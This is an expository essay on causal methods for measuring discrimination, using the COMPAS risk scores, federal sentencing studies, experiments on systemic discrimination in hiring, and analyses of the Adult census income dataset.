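COMPAS, made by Northpointe (now Equivant), is a tool that courts in several American states use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It scores each defendant from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 11,000 people in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had reoffended within two years. Among those who had not reoffended, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants but only 23% of White defendants as higher risk, according to *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*. Among those who had reoffended, it had rated 48% of White defendants and 28% of Black defendants as low risk. Northpointe replied that a score meant the same thing for both races, because Black and White defendants with the same score reoffended at similar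 rates.

Both sides can be right. Suppose there are two racial groups of 200 people, and in both groups 60% of people with a high score reoffend and 30% of people with a low score do. Half of the first group gets a high score, but only a quarter of the second does. In the first group, 110 people will not reoffend, and 40 of them (36%) have a high score. In the second, 125 will not reoffend, and 20 of them (16%) have a high score. Each score carries the same risk in both groups, yet people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to get a high score if they are in the first group. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score can't be equally reliable for both and also have the same error rates for both. Researchers therefore turned to causal methods to investigate where the difference comes from.

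Some papers misdescribe the setting. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, write that the Broward scores concern people released early from prison on parole. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, correctly describe the people scored as defendants awaiting trial. The county used the scores to help decide whom to hold in jail before trial.

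In some states, officials also include scores like these in a report that the judge reads before sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores but not to let them determine the sentence.

### Race, age and criminal record on the graph

Plečko and Bareinboim apply their usual template to the Broward data. Race is the protected attribute, comparing White defendants, the reference group, with all others. Age and sex are the confounders. The mediators are the number of juvenile offences, the number of prior offences and the seriousness of the current charge. The outcome is either whether the person reoffended within two years or whether Northpointe predicted it, and all of these variables may influence it. They write that race may affect the mediators because of "an existing societal bias in policing and criminal justice".

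The total effect of race on the score would include any direct influence of race and any influence through the criminal record. If police arrest Black teenagers for things that they let White teenagers get away with, and the score later counts those arrests, the total effect includes the resulting difference in scores. It leaves out the part of the racial gap due to age, because changing a defendant's race in the model would not change his age. Young people reoffend more often than older people, so a group of defendants who are younger on average will have higher scores.

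The age difference between Black and White defendants may partly result from policing, because the data contain only people whom the police arrested. If police stop young Black men more readily than young White men, the Black defendants will tend to be younger. An analysis based on the graph would still count the effect of this age difference as spurious.

### Three parts of the gap

Plečko and Bareinboim split the raw gap with the three-part formula that Zhang and Bareinboim used for hiring. They measured the indirect and spurious effects in reverse, which makes them negative. The table below changes their signs so that the parts add up to the raw gap. Figures are in percentage points, with 95% margins of error in brackets. The direct and indirect effects are averages for White defendants.

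| Part of the gap | Actual reoffending | Northpointe's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 (±2.6) | 6.0 (±3.0) |
| Indirect, through criminal record | 5.1 (±1.2) | 7.7 (±1.5) |
| Spurious, through age and sex | 3.2 (±1.5) | 3.8 (±1.6) |
| Total effect (direct + indirect) | 5.0 | 13.7 |
| Raw gap | 8.2 | 17.5 |

Non-White defendants were about 8 percentage points more likely to reoffend, and Northpointe was about 17 points more likely to predict that they would. The 9-point gap that people often quote for COMPAS is close to the first figure, so it describes actual reoffending rather than the tool's predictions.

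To turn the figures into a verdict, Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a court that accepts the spurious part, so that a prediction may reflect age and sex, but not the direct or indirect part. They then apply two rules:

1. If the court does not accept a channel, its effect on the predictions must be zero.
2. If the court accepts a channel, its effect on the predictions must equal its effect on actual reoffending.

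The second rule stops a vendor from exaggerating a difference that it is allowed to use. If age accounts for 3 points of the gap in reoffending, the vendor can't make age account for 10 points of the gap in predictions.

Northpointe's predictions break the first rule. Plečko and Bareinboim count the direct effect of 6 points as disparate treatment and the indirect effect of 7.7 points as disparate impact. The spurious part satisfies the second rule, because the difference between 3.8 and 3.2 points could easily be due to chance. They then adjusted the data to remove the direct and indirect effects and trained their own predictor. In its predictions, both effects were within a point of zero, and the raw gap was about 2 points, nearly all of it due to age and sex.

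Closing the raw gap would not have achieved this. In earlier work on the same data, Plečko and Bareinboim tried three standard methods for equalizing rates of predicted reoffending across races. One gives some training examples more weight than others, one adds equal rates as a constraint during training, and one sets a different cut-off for each race. All three shrank the raw gap substantially, but the separate effects did not all fall to zero. A tool's raw gap can be small because one channel offsets another, as happened with the care agency's penalty on women.

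### Does Northpointe use race?

Sources disagree on whether COMPAS uses race as an input. Plečko and Bareinboim list it as one, and a direct effect of 6 points looks like evidence that the tool takes race into account. Nabi and Shpitser write that race is not an input, and ProPublica reported that the questionnaire does not ask about it. If race is not an input, the charge of disparate treatment is mistaken as it stands.

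The tool can have a direct effect in this analysis without using race, because it uses information the researchers don't have. Nabi and Shpitser mention family history and social status. If either differs by race and raises the score, its influence ends up in the direct effect, as a missing credit score's did in the mortgage studies. The 6 points would then belong to the indirect effect. A lawyer would have to argue disparate impact, and Northpointe could try to justify the questions.

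Rounding may also account for some of the difference between the 8-point gap in reoffending and the 17-point gap in predictions. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Plečko and Bareinboim describe an invented company that has hired 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male ones. A program trained to give the most likely yes-or-no answer would reject every woman and accept every man, turning a 2-point gap into a 100-point gap. When they converted the COMPAS scores into yes-or-no predictions with a 50% cut-off, rounding had a marked effect on all three channels. A judge would treat two defendants more alike after reading "48%" and "52%" than after reading "low risk" and "high risk".

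Nabi and Shpitser's results are based on fewer variables. They compared only Black and White defendants, with prior convictions as the sole mediator, and measured the direct effect as an odds ratio, where 1 means no effect. For actual reoffending they estimated 1.3. If 40% of White defendants would reoffend, this ratio would mean that about 46% would reoffend if they were Black and had the same convictions. Plečko and Bareinboim found no direct effect on the same outcome, probably in part because they also accounted for juvenile offences and the current charge. Nabi and Shpitser's direct effect includes any effect of race through those two variables.

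For Northpointe's predictions, Nabi and Shpitser estimated an odds ratio of 2.1 and concluded that the model was "severely discriminatory". This result deserves less weight because they did not have the model and approximated it by predicting high scores from convictions, age and sex. A tool that used only those three inputs would ignore race, so there would be no direct effect of race. The 2.1 must therefore reflect either the inputs they lacked or how they approximated the model, and their analysis can't separate the two.

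### What removing each channel costs

A court that objects to a channel will want to know how much worse the predictions would be without it. In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) measure prediction quality with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A perfect tool has an AUROC of 100%, and a coin toss has 50%.

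They trained a separate predictor for every combination of channels to remove. The loss from removing a channel depends on which others have already been removed, so they averaged it over all six orders.

| Channel removed | Loss of AUROC | Reduction in the raw gap |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Almost none | Not stated |
| Indirect, through criminal record | About 12% | 5 points |
| Spurious, through age and sex | About 6% | 3 points |

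A loss of 12% is large on this scale, since a tool with an AUROC of 70% would fall to around 60%, about halfway to chance. Removing the direct effect reduces accuracy by almost nothing, because race has no direct effect on actual reoffending in these data and a predictor gains nothing from using race directly. Northpointe therefore could not defend a direct effect by pointing to accuracy.

The 12% probably overstates what a court would have to give up. Plečko and Bareinboim introduce their method with a simple linear model, in which the protected attribute changes the mediator by β and the mediator has a weight of γ in the outcome. The indirect effect is β × γ. The only way for the predictor to make this zero is to give the mediator no weight at all, and part of the resulting loss is

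γ² × (variance of the mediator among people with the same attribute)

This part is the loss from no longer distinguishing a White defendant with ten prior offences from a White defendant with none, so it has nothing to do with race. The COMPAS predictors are neural networks, which can use the record in more flexible ways, but the same pressure to ignore it applies to them.

An analyst could keep that information by comparing each defendant's record with those of other people of the same race. Chiappa and Gillam corrected loan applicants' finances in a similar way and lost no accuracy. But a Black and a White defendant with identical records would then get different scores, and the White defendant could call that disparate treatment.

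Nabi and Shpitser measured how much accuracy was lost by removing only the direct effect of race. Their unrestricted model predicted reoffending correctly for 67.8% of the people in the test data. A model that used race, but with the direct odds ratio constrained to between 0.95 and 1.05, was correct for 66.4%, a loss of 1.4 percentage points. A model that did not use race was correct for 64.0%, a loss of 3.8 points.

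### Does a criminal record explain the gap?

In both columns of the first table, the largest part of the gap runs through the criminal record. Nabi and Shpitser treat prior convictions as a fair basis for prediction, though they say this is only for illustration. That makes the record an explaining variable, in the terms used for loans, whereas Plečko and Bareinboim's imaginary court treats it as a proxy.

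There is a good case for accepting the influence of criminal history on the score. People who have offended often are more likely to offend again, and judges considered criminal history long before they had software. The loss of AUROC suggests how much predictive information a court would lose by ignoring the record. It would detain more people who would not have reoffended and release more who would. A defendant's convictions are also at least partly a result of what he did, whereas he had no say in his race or age.

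A criminal record reflects what the police and courts did as well as what the defendant did. Suppose that half the people in each of two groups commit an offence within two years, and that police arrest 60% of the offenders in one group and 40% in the other. Official figures will show that 30% of the first group reoffended and 20% of the second, although the groups offended at the same rate. Past arrests will differ in the same direction, because the same police made them. A tool trained on these data will give the first group higher scores, and it will look accurate because the figures used to check it have the same bias.

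For this reason, the 5-point indirect effect on actual reoffending doesn't settle the argument. In the Broward data, "actual reoffending" means offences that came to the attention of the police, so the effect doesn't prove that the vendor's scores reflect a real tendency for people with longer records to reoffend more. Plečko and Bareinboim interpret the 5 points as a sign of bias in the real world, but the data could also mean that the groups offend at different rates, perhaps because of poverty. The loss of AUROC has the same weakness, because it measures how well a model predicts arrests.

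The objection applies more to some offences than to others. Police usually learn of a burglary because the victim calls them, but they find drugs by searching people they have chosen. The current charge also depends on what prosecutors decide to file. A court could reasonably accept convictions for serious offences with victims and reject juvenile arrests for minor ones. That would require a separate path-specific effect for each, which the graph can't provide because it has one variable for all prior offences.

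Until someone collects better data, the verdict on discrimination depends on how a court classifies the record. Using the effects on Northpointe's predictions from the first table, the table below adds up the parts that remain objectionable on each view.

| What the court accepts as justified | Gap it objects to | Total effect of race |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.5 points | 13.7 points |
| Age and sex | 13.7 points | 13.7 points |
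| Criminal record | 9.8 points | 13.7 points |
| Age, sex and criminal record | 6.0 points | 13.7 points |

Plečko and Bareinboim have used three of the four rows for the same data. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, the court accepts only age and sex. In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, an imaginary team from ProPublica proposes a predictor that keeps the influence of the record and removes the direct and spurious effects. In *Mind the Gap*, the court accepts everything except the direct effect. Each time they assume the court's decision without arguing for it, and in the first paper they call the choice arbitrary.

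The total effect is the right measure in the second row, because someone who believes that the record mostly reflects unequal policing and that age is fair to consider should object to exactly 13.7 points of the gap. A defender of the total effect could say that this view is common and reasonable. But the total effect would leave out nearly 4 points in the first row and overstate the problem by more than double in the last.

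Even apart from the 6 points, accepting the record doesn't clear Northpointe completely. Under the second of Plečko and Bareinboim's rules, the record should account for about 5.1 points of the gap in predictions, as it does in actual reoffending, but it accounts for 7.7. The margins of error overlap slightly, so the excess could be chance. In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim examine the score before rounding and report no violation through the record, which suggests the cut-off may have produced the excess.

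### A graph in which race has no effect

Every row of that table assumes that race influences the criminal record. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, a 2025 study, dropped that assumption and let software look for a graph in the data. It also allowed for hidden confounders, such as a neighbourhood that affects both a person's record and their score. Many different causal models can then produce the same data, so an analyst can calculate only a range for each effect. The method has three steps:

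1. Software finds the graphs that are compatible with the data.
2. The researchers rule out those that contradict common knowledge, for example any in which the current charge influences a person's race.
3. An algorithm generates thousands of complete models that fit both the data and the remaining graph, calculates the effect in each, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results.

The researchers compared Black defendants with everyone else and counted any score above 5 as high. On this definition, the raw gap is 25.4 points. In the graph they arrived at, race shares hidden causes with other variables but has no arrow leading to the score, either directly or through the record. The direct, indirect and total effects are therefore all zero, and the whole gap is spurious, with a range of 23.5 to 27.7 points.

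On this graph COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race, since changing a defendant's race would not change the score. The researchers still call the gap unfair. They argue that a program can infer something like a defendant's postcode from its inputs and so disadvantage Black defendants even when race has no causal effect. They say a spurious path might be acceptable if the outcome were actual reoffending, but a vendor chooses what affects its score. This resembles the argument about the firm that hired no believers, where the total effect was also zero but the rule still needed a justification.

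The range for race is narrow only because the graph contains no causal routes from race, so there was no causal effect to divide. When the researchers took age as the protected attribute, the graph contained causal routes, and the ranges became too wide to be much use. The direct effect of being over 30 lay between −23.5 and +0.1 points, and the range for the spurious part was more than 40 points wide.

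It is hard to believe that race has no influence on criminal records, as this graph implies. The researchers suggest postcode as a possible hidden common cause. But postcode does not determine race, while the race of a child's parents may well have affected where the family could live. If so, neighbourhood is a mediator, and the influence of race through it belongs in the total effect. The software could not settle this, and the researchers accepted a hidden common cause wherever the data allowed one. They warn that a different algorithm could produce a different graph. The total effect of race accounts for more than three-quarters of the gap in predictions on Plečko and Bareinboim's graph and none of it on this one.

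## Federal sentences and job references: where the total effect catches what the direct effect misses

The direct effect describes a single decision, but decisions usually come in sequence, and the person who makes the last one relies on what others have recorded. If those people discriminated, she can apply an even-handed rule and still pass their discrimination on. This is the best argument for the total effect, and it matters most where several officials handle the same person in turn.

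### A biased reference and a fair employer

Suppose 100 men and 100 women have done the same job equally well. Their manager is biased and writes strong references for 60 of the men but only 40 of the women. A new employer, unaware of the bias, hires 70% of the people with strong references and 20% of those with ordinary ones, regardless of sex.

| | Men | Women | Women, if the employer corrects for the bias |
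|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a strong reference | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Hiring rate, strong reference | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Hiring rate, ordinary reference | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Overall hiring rate | 50% | 40% | 50% |

The direct effect of sex on the employer's decision is zero, because the employer is equally likely to hire a man and a woman with the same kind of reference. An auditor who sent the employer identical applications under men's and women's names would find no difference in hiring. But the total effect of being a woman is −10 percentage points, because women are 20 points less likely to get a strong reference, and a strong reference adds 50 points to the chance of being hired.

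The last column shows what happens if the employer learns of the manager's bias and corrects for it. Women now get jobs at the same rate as men, so the total effect is zero, but the direct effect is 10 points in women's favour. An auditor who looked only at the direct effect would clear the employer while it passed the bias on, and object once the employer corrected for it. At the care agency, the total effect misled the auditor in this way.

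US law has dealt with a similar problem since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) uses the case to show what a direct effect leaves out. Duke Power required a high school diploma from anyone who wanted to transfer between jobs. It applied the rule to Black and White employees alike, so race had no direct effect. But fewer Black employees had diplomas, partly because of discrimination in schools, and a diploma had no bearing on whether someone could do the work. The Court ruled against the company.

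### From arrest to sentence

Rehavi and Starr (2014), in *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences*, asked whether Black and White men arrested by US federal agents for the same crimes receive the same prison time. Earlier researchers had mostly compared people with the same recommended sentence under the federal guidelines, a points system based on the seriousness of the crime and the offender's record. Rehavi and Starr objected that the recommendation itself depends on the prosecutor's charges and any plea deal. About 97% of federal convictions come from guilty pleas.

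Prosecutors have a lot of freedom in choosing charges. In one of Rehavi and Starr's examples, police find a gun in the car that took a man to a burglary. The prosecutor can charge him with burglary alone, which lawyers call "swallowing the gun", or can also charge him with carrying a firearm during a violent crime. The second charge has a mandatory minimum, which requires the judge to add at least five years to the sentence for burglary.

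To see the effect of such choices, Rehavi and Starr linked arrest records from the marshals with records from the prosecutors, the courts and the Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines. They followed 36,659 male US citizens from their arrests in fiscal years 2006 to 2008. The cases involved violent, property, weapons and regulatory offenses. The main analysis leaves out drug cases because the charging data don't record the quantity of drugs.

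The Black men received 65 months on average and the White men 38, counting anyone who avoided prison as zero. Much of this difference came from the arrest offence and the defendants' criminal records. The table shows the gap that remained at the median sentence as Rehavi and Starr controlled for more factors.

| What the comparison holds equal | Black–White gap in sentence length |
|---|---|
| Arrest offence and criminal record | 13% |
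| Also age, education and federal court district | 9% |
| Also whether the first charges carried a mandatory minimum | 4% |

The 9% gap is the total effect of race from the moment of arrest, if the comparison has captured every other relevant difference between the men. It includes the effects of what prosecutors and judges did afterwards. More than half of the gap disappears among men whose charges were equally severe, so the prosecutor's choice of charge can account for that share. A typical White arrestee had a 7.5% chance of facing a mandatory minimum, compared with 12.4% for a comparable Black arrestee.

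The charge may explain more than that. Rehavi and Starr assumed that a charge had no mandatory minimum whenever the records were unclear, so they missed many charges that had one. When they instead used the Sentencing Commission's more reliable record of the final charges, the gap fell to about 3%, which could be due to chance, and it disappeared among the longer sentences.

Comparing only men with the same charge hides the part of the sentencing gap that comes from prosecutors' charging decisions. Suppose a judge ignores race and adds exactly five years whenever a charge carries a mandatory minimum. With the charging rates above, Black men would receive about three months more on average than comparable White men (4.9% of 60 months), but a comparison of men with the same charge would show no gap.

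Comparing defendants with the same charge can also hide unfairness by the judge. If prosecutors overlook a White man's gun in marginal cases but charge a Black man for his, the Black men who face the gun charge will, on average, have committed less serious offenses than the White men who face it. A judge who gives both groups the same sentence is then punishing the Black men more harshly for what they did, but the estimated direct effect is zero.

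An arrest offence only roughly describes what somebody did, so the 9% gap could partly reflect Black men committing worse versions of the same crimes. Rehavi and Starr checked this by adding details from the arresting officers' notes, such as whether there was a weapon or a child victim. Among cases with notes, the gap was about 6% whether or not they included these details. Poverty, measured by whether a man had a publicly funded lawyer, didn't explain the gap either. There could still be relevant facts that nobody recorded. Police bias would probably make the estimate too low, though, because officers who exaggerated Black suspects' offences would make those crimes look more serious on arrest than they were.

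### What the Sentencing Commission holds equal

The latest official report on the subject, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Demographic Differences in Federal Sentencing* (2023), covers 309,411 people sentenced in fiscal years 2017 through 2021. It finds that Black men received sentences 13.4% longer than those of similar White men. Black men were also 23.4% less likely to get probation instead of prison. Among men sentenced to prison, the gap in length was 4.7%.

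"Similar" here means similar at the end of the case. The Commission controls for the recommended sentence, the final score for the seriousness of the offence, and whether a mandatory minimum applied, all of which depend on the prosecutor's charge or the plea deal. The probation analysis leaves out everyone who faced a mandatory minimum, since the judge could not have given them probation. A Black man who lost his chance of probation because a prosecutor chose a harsher charge therefore doesn't count towards the 23.4%.

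The Commission also controls for whether the judge went below the recommended range without a government request. That choice is part of the judge's own decision, so if judges make it more often for White men, controlling for it removes some of the direct effect as well.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission kept a new control if it was statistically significant and made the model fit the data better. That rule is sensible for predicting sentences but poor for measuring discrimination, because a variable through which a prosecutor's discrimination affects the judge's sentence will easily meet it. Economists call such a variable a "bad control". The Commission acknowledges that it lacked data on charging and plea bargaining, and it doesn't claim to have found the cause of the gaps.

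The Commission's 13.4% gap is larger than Rehavi and Starr's 9%, even though the Commission's study holds more of the process equal. The two studies cover different cases and years. When Rehavi and Starr added drug and child pornography cases, their gap rose to between 11% and 13%. They also compared men within the same court district, because sentences are harsher for everyone in the districts where Black arrests are concentrated. District isn't among the Commission's listed controls.

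The studies also differ on where the gap arises. The Commission finds most of it in the choice between probation and prison, while Rehavi and Starr found that comparable Black and White arrestees were equally likely to go to prison and differed only in how long they stayed. The Commission's controls would shrink a gap in sentence length that came from charging, but they don't obviously explain why it finds a gap in who gets probation. The fall from 9% to 4% is cleaner evidence of what the controls hide than the difference between the studies, because both figures describe the same men.

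The same issue arises with sex. Starr (2012), in *Estimating Gender Disparities in Federal Criminal Cases*, held the arrest offence and criminal record equal and found a gap in women's favour that averaged over 60%. She argues that earlier studies found much smaller gaps because they neglected charging, plea bargaining and fact-finding. If her figure means that men's sentences were 60% longer, women's were about 38% shorter, compared with the Commission's figure of 29%.

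### How bias passes from one evaluator to the next

In a revised version of their paper, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024) distinguish three quantities:

- Direct discrimination is the direct effect of group membership on one decision-maker's choice.
- Total discrimination is the difference in average treatment between people from the two groups who were equally qualified at some starting point, which the researcher chooses.
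- Systemic discrimination is the part of total discrimination that would remain if the decision-maker applied one group's rule to both. It comes from discrimination in other decisions.

Total discrimination is the sum of direct and systemic discrimination, provided that the researcher uses one group as the baseline for the first and the other group as the baseline for the second, as with direct and indirect effects. For the women with the biased manager, direct discrimination by the new employer is zero and systemic discrimination is 10 points.

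The researchers' 2022 version includes a laboratory experiment close to this example. A hundred people counted the zeros in grids of ones and zeros. The researchers assigned each person to group a or group b at random, so there was no reason to expect either group to be better at the task. Next, 300 "Recommenders" estimated how many grids each worker had solved. They saw a score that the researchers had distorted, so that on average it was one grid too high for group a and one too low for group b. "Evaluators" then made their own estimates from the Recommenders' assessments. Recommenders and Evaluators both earned more for accurate answers.

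When Recommenders couldn't see which group a worker belonged to, the bias reached the Evaluators uncorrected. Recommenders who could see the group and knew exactly how the score was biased corrected only part of the bias, and the Evaluators after them made no significant correction. The researchers suggest that the Evaluators wrongly assumed no bias was left. If so, warning the second reviewer about the first is a weak remedy, even when the second reviewer is paid for accuracy and has no prejudice about the groups.

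The 2022 version also reports a test with 208 real hiring managers. In an earlier study by Devah Pager, 34% of White applicants for entry-level jobs advanced in the hiring process, compared with 14% of equally qualified Black applicants. Bohren and colleagues used these rates to decide how many of their invented applicants would have entry-level experience: two in six of those with White names and one in six of those with Black names. The managers rated how likely they were to hire each applicant on a scale of 1 to 10, and the Black applicants scored 0.46 lower. Black applicants with the same experience as White applicants scored only 0.08 lower, which could easily be chance. The other 0.39 came from the difference in experience, even though the researchers had told the managers about Pager's results. The margin of error for that estimate just includes zero.

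A later experiment replaced experience with references. The researchers gave a language model the same résumés under men's and women's names and asked it to write recommendation letters for jobs in science and engineering. The letters for men and women differed in tone, as human referees' letters do. Then 296 hiring managers rated applicants of three kinds:

- a man's name with a letter written for a man
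- a woman's name with the same letter, after a change of name and pronouns
- a woman's name with a letter written for a woman

The table shows men's advantage as a percentage of a standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings vary. Each direct figure is the difference between the other two rows.

| | Likelihood of hiring | Expected wage |
|---|---|---|
| Total: man with man's letter, compared with woman with woman's letter | 28.6 | 31.4 |
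| Direct: same letter, different name | about 2 | about −11 |
| Systemic: woman with man's letter, compared with woman with woman's letter | 26.6 | 42.7 |

Neither direct estimate was distinguishable from zero, and the one for wages favoured women. A test that swapped only the names would therefore have found no discrimination by the managers, yet they offered men with men's letters 21% more than women with women's letters.

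The researchers scored each letter for language about ability, leadership and independence, but these scores explained almost none of the difference in ratings, so nobody knows what in the women's letters put managers off. A language model wrote the letters, so the effect of letters by human referees may be larger or smaller. But the model had the same résumé each time, so differences in candidate quality can't explain the result.

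Bohren and colleagues also sent invented applications to car companies. Among applicants with no experience, 25.6% of those with White names got a reply, compared with 13.2% of those with Black names. Among applicants with one previous job in the trade, the rates were 31% and 27%. An audit that used only experienced applicants would find a four-point gap and leave out the Black applicants who never got a first job.

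The effect of missing a first job depends on how many other jobs are available. Few people of either race gain experience when vacancies are very scarce, and nearly everyone eventually gets a first job when they are plentiful. The researchers combined their reply rates with the number of local vacancies and managers' estimates of how often a reply leads to a job. In a town with a typical number of vacancies, total discrimination in the second job was nearly twice the direct discrimination.

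### What else the total effect includes

Suppose instead that the manager is fair and the job is loading lorries. He writes strong references for anyone who can lift the heaviest loads, which 60% of the men and 40% of the women can do, and the new employer also needs people to lift heavy loads. The first two columns of the table stay the same and the total effect is still −10 points, but it is no longer obvious that anyone has discriminated. Bohren and colleagues similarly point out that measures that include every earlier influence combine discrimination with differences such as innate physical capacity.

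Their solution is to compare people who were equally qualified at a chosen starting point. This helps if the starting point comes before the discrimination and after the differences that nobody wants to count. There may be no such point, and the choice can reverse the result. In an invented example, a nurse records a patient's family history and a doctor then decides whether to recommend a cancer test. Three economists look for racial discrimination:

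- One gives doctors identical files and finds that they recommend the test slightly less often for White patients.
- Another has patients tell the nurse identical histories and finds that doctors recommend it slightly more often for White patients, because nurses describe their histories in more serious terms.
- Another compares patients who have the same underlying cancer status and finds that doctors recommend it much more often for White patients. Black patients are less likely to know whether their parents had cancer, because their families had less contact with doctors.

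The economists answered different questions, and none of them made a mistake. A report of "the total effect" would be hard to interpret unless it stated the starting point.

Rehavi and Starr's 9% estimate starts at arrest and holds the criminal record equal, so it leaves out any extra time that Black men serve because police arrested them more readily in the past, which was the disputed route in the COMPAS scores. Rehavi and Starr say that it also excludes the effect of living in a district with harsher sentences, although the racial make-up of a district's arrests might itself affect how harsh its courts are. An earlier starting point would include these effects, but also any real difference in how often people offend. The 9% is persuasive as a measure of discrimination partly because it isn't the total effect of race over a lifetime.

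The total effect also cannot identify who is responsible. The new employer's records contain a 10-point gap whether the manager, the employer or nobody is at fault. In another of the 2022 experiments, two companies paid people according to how hard they appeared to have worked, but one paid members of one group less. People who expected to be paid less put in less effort, so they earned less from the other company too, although it treated everybody alike. An auditor who measured the total effect at that second company would find a gap that the first had caused. Rehavi and Starr could trace much of the sentencing gap to prosecutors only because they compared the total effect with a narrower estimate that held the charge equal.

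The total effect measures how different people's outcomes would be, from a stated starting point, if they had belonged to the other group, whoever or whatever caused the difference. This is useful to someone in prison, since the extra months are just as long whether a judge or a prosecutor added them. It is also useful to a legislature, which is responsible for the whole system. Rehavi and Starr calculate that removing the 9% gap would eventually reduce the number of Black men in federal custody by nearly 8,000, from about 95,000, and that most of the reduction could come from ending the disparity in mandatory minimum charges. Congress could act on that by changing the law on mandatory minimums, without first proving that any particular prosecutor was biased.

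When a defendant accuses a judge of bias, the direct effect is a closer measure than the total effect, because the accusation concerns the judge's own conduct. An employer's case falls somewhere in between, since after *Griggs* even a rule it applies to everyone has to be relevant to the job.

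## Census income data: opposite breakdowns of the same gap

If splitting the total effect into parts reliably fixes its faults, analysts who split the same gap should get similar parts. The Adult dataset is a good place to check this because many researchers have tested their methods on it. It holds US census records from the 1990s on 48,842 people, including their age, education, marital status, occupation and weekly working hours. The outcome is whether a person's income was over $50,000 a year. According to *Bias in OLAP Queries* (2018), 30% of the men and 11% of the women had incomes above that level, a raw gap of 19 points.

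Zhang and colleagues applied their path-specific method to these records, with marital status as the proxy. They estimated that sex had an effect of 2.5 points directly and 17.5 points through marital status. By their 5-point threshold, there was no direct discrimination against women but a lot of indirect discrimination.

*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, a 2026 paper, uses a revised version of the dataset and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It treats education as a confounder and weekly hours as the only mediator, and attributes about 16 of the 19 points to the direct effect. In *CausalFairnessInAction*, Mahajan trained a program to predict who has a high income and found a gap of 20.3 points in its predictions. The mediators, education and occupation, carried 3.9 points, and the direct effect was 16.5.

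The two breakdowns lead to different repairs. Zhang and colleagues altered the records until the effect through marital status fell to 4.9 points, just under their threshold. Mahajan concludes that a prediction model must eliminate at least the 16.5 points that come directly from sex.

### The direct effect is whatever the listed mediators leave over

Two more analyses of Adult help show how much the direct effect changes with the list of mediators, as it did in the mortgage studies. The software in *Bias in OLAP Queries* chose its own mediators and confounders, including marital status, education and occupation, and estimated a direct effect of about 1 point. A second analysis in the 2026 paper added the variable "relationship", which records whether someone is a husband, wife, child and so on, and treated it as a confounder.

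| Analysis | Marital status or relationship in the graph? | Direct effect (positive means women do worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahajan | No | 16.5 points |
| *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis*, first analysis | No | About 16 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | Marital status | 2.5 points |
| *Bias in OLAP Queries* | Marital status | About 1 point |
| *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis*, second analysis | Relationship | −0.5 points |

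Most of the disagreement comes from whether the causal graph includes one variable about a person's household. When the graph leaves it out, its influence is counted as part of the direct effect.

Coarse measurement has a similar result. The first 2026 analysis sorted working hours into 20-hour bands, so a woman who works 41 hours and a man who works 59 are counted as working the same hours. If he earns more because of the extra 18 hours, the difference in income is included in the direct effect. Zhang and colleagues reduced every variable to two values to keep the calculation manageable, which loses even more detail.

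Marital status is also a poor guide to what happened to these women. The dataset contains more married men than married women. Every American marriage at the time joined a man and a woman, so the dataset must leave out many wives, perhaps because they had no paid work. Some of the 17.5 points may therefore come from who is in the data. *Bias in OLAP Queries* adds that the income figure comes from tax forms, which couples can file jointly, so it could be the household's income. If so, a wife with low earnings can count as a high earner because of her husband's income, and the gap would look like a difference between married and single people whatever employers did. The paper concludes that the dataset "should not be used to investigate gender discrimination".

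Mahajan calls the 16.5 points disparate treatment, but even with better records, a direct effect on income would not describe any one person's decision. Whether a person's annual income passes $50,000 depends on years of choices by employers, by families and by the person herself.

Zhang and colleagues also analysed 60,421 records from the 2001 Dutch census, with occupation as the outcome and marital status again as the proxy. This time the direct effect was 22.0 points and the effect through marital status was 0.1, so their method does not always attribute the gap to marriage. But the direct effect is again what remains after the effects through measured variables are accounted for. The Dutch data include people's level of education, and if men and women at the same level studied different subjects, any effect of the subject on their occupation would count as direct.

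### Graphs that software draws from the data

An analyst who doesn't trust her own list could use software to infer the graph. The PC algorithm, which Zhang and colleagues used, starts with a line between every pair of variables. It deletes the line between any two variables that are unrelated when others are held fixed, then turns the remaining lines into arrows where the data allow only one direction.

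Researchers have run PC on Adult at least three times, with different results on whether an arrow runs from sex to income. Zhang and colleagues found one using 11 variables, while Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, found none using seven. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, found one, then tried two other algorithms on the same variables. GES, which searches for the best-fitting graph, found an arrow from sex to income but no route from race. FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, found a definite route to income from marital status but not from sex, race or age.

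The directions of the arrows are harder to determine, because different directions can fit the same data equally well. Binkytė and colleagues generated 100,000 records from a graph with seven arrows and ran PC, FCI and GES on them. Each algorithm found all seven connections but determined the direction of only four, and more records would not have helped. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) reports that PC, GES and a third algorithm also frequently failed to produce a single definite graph on Adult.

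On Adult, the algorithms could not determine the direction of some edges, including the one between sex and age, so Binkytė and colleagues tried both directions for that edge. They treated marital status as a proxy, education as an explaining variable, and age as a proxy whenever it was a mediator. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the graphs from the three algorithms.

| | Lowest | Highest |
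|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 15.7 points | 19.6 points |
| Effect through proxies only | −0.3 points | 18.4 points |
| Effect through routes that include education | −2.7 points | 13.2 points |

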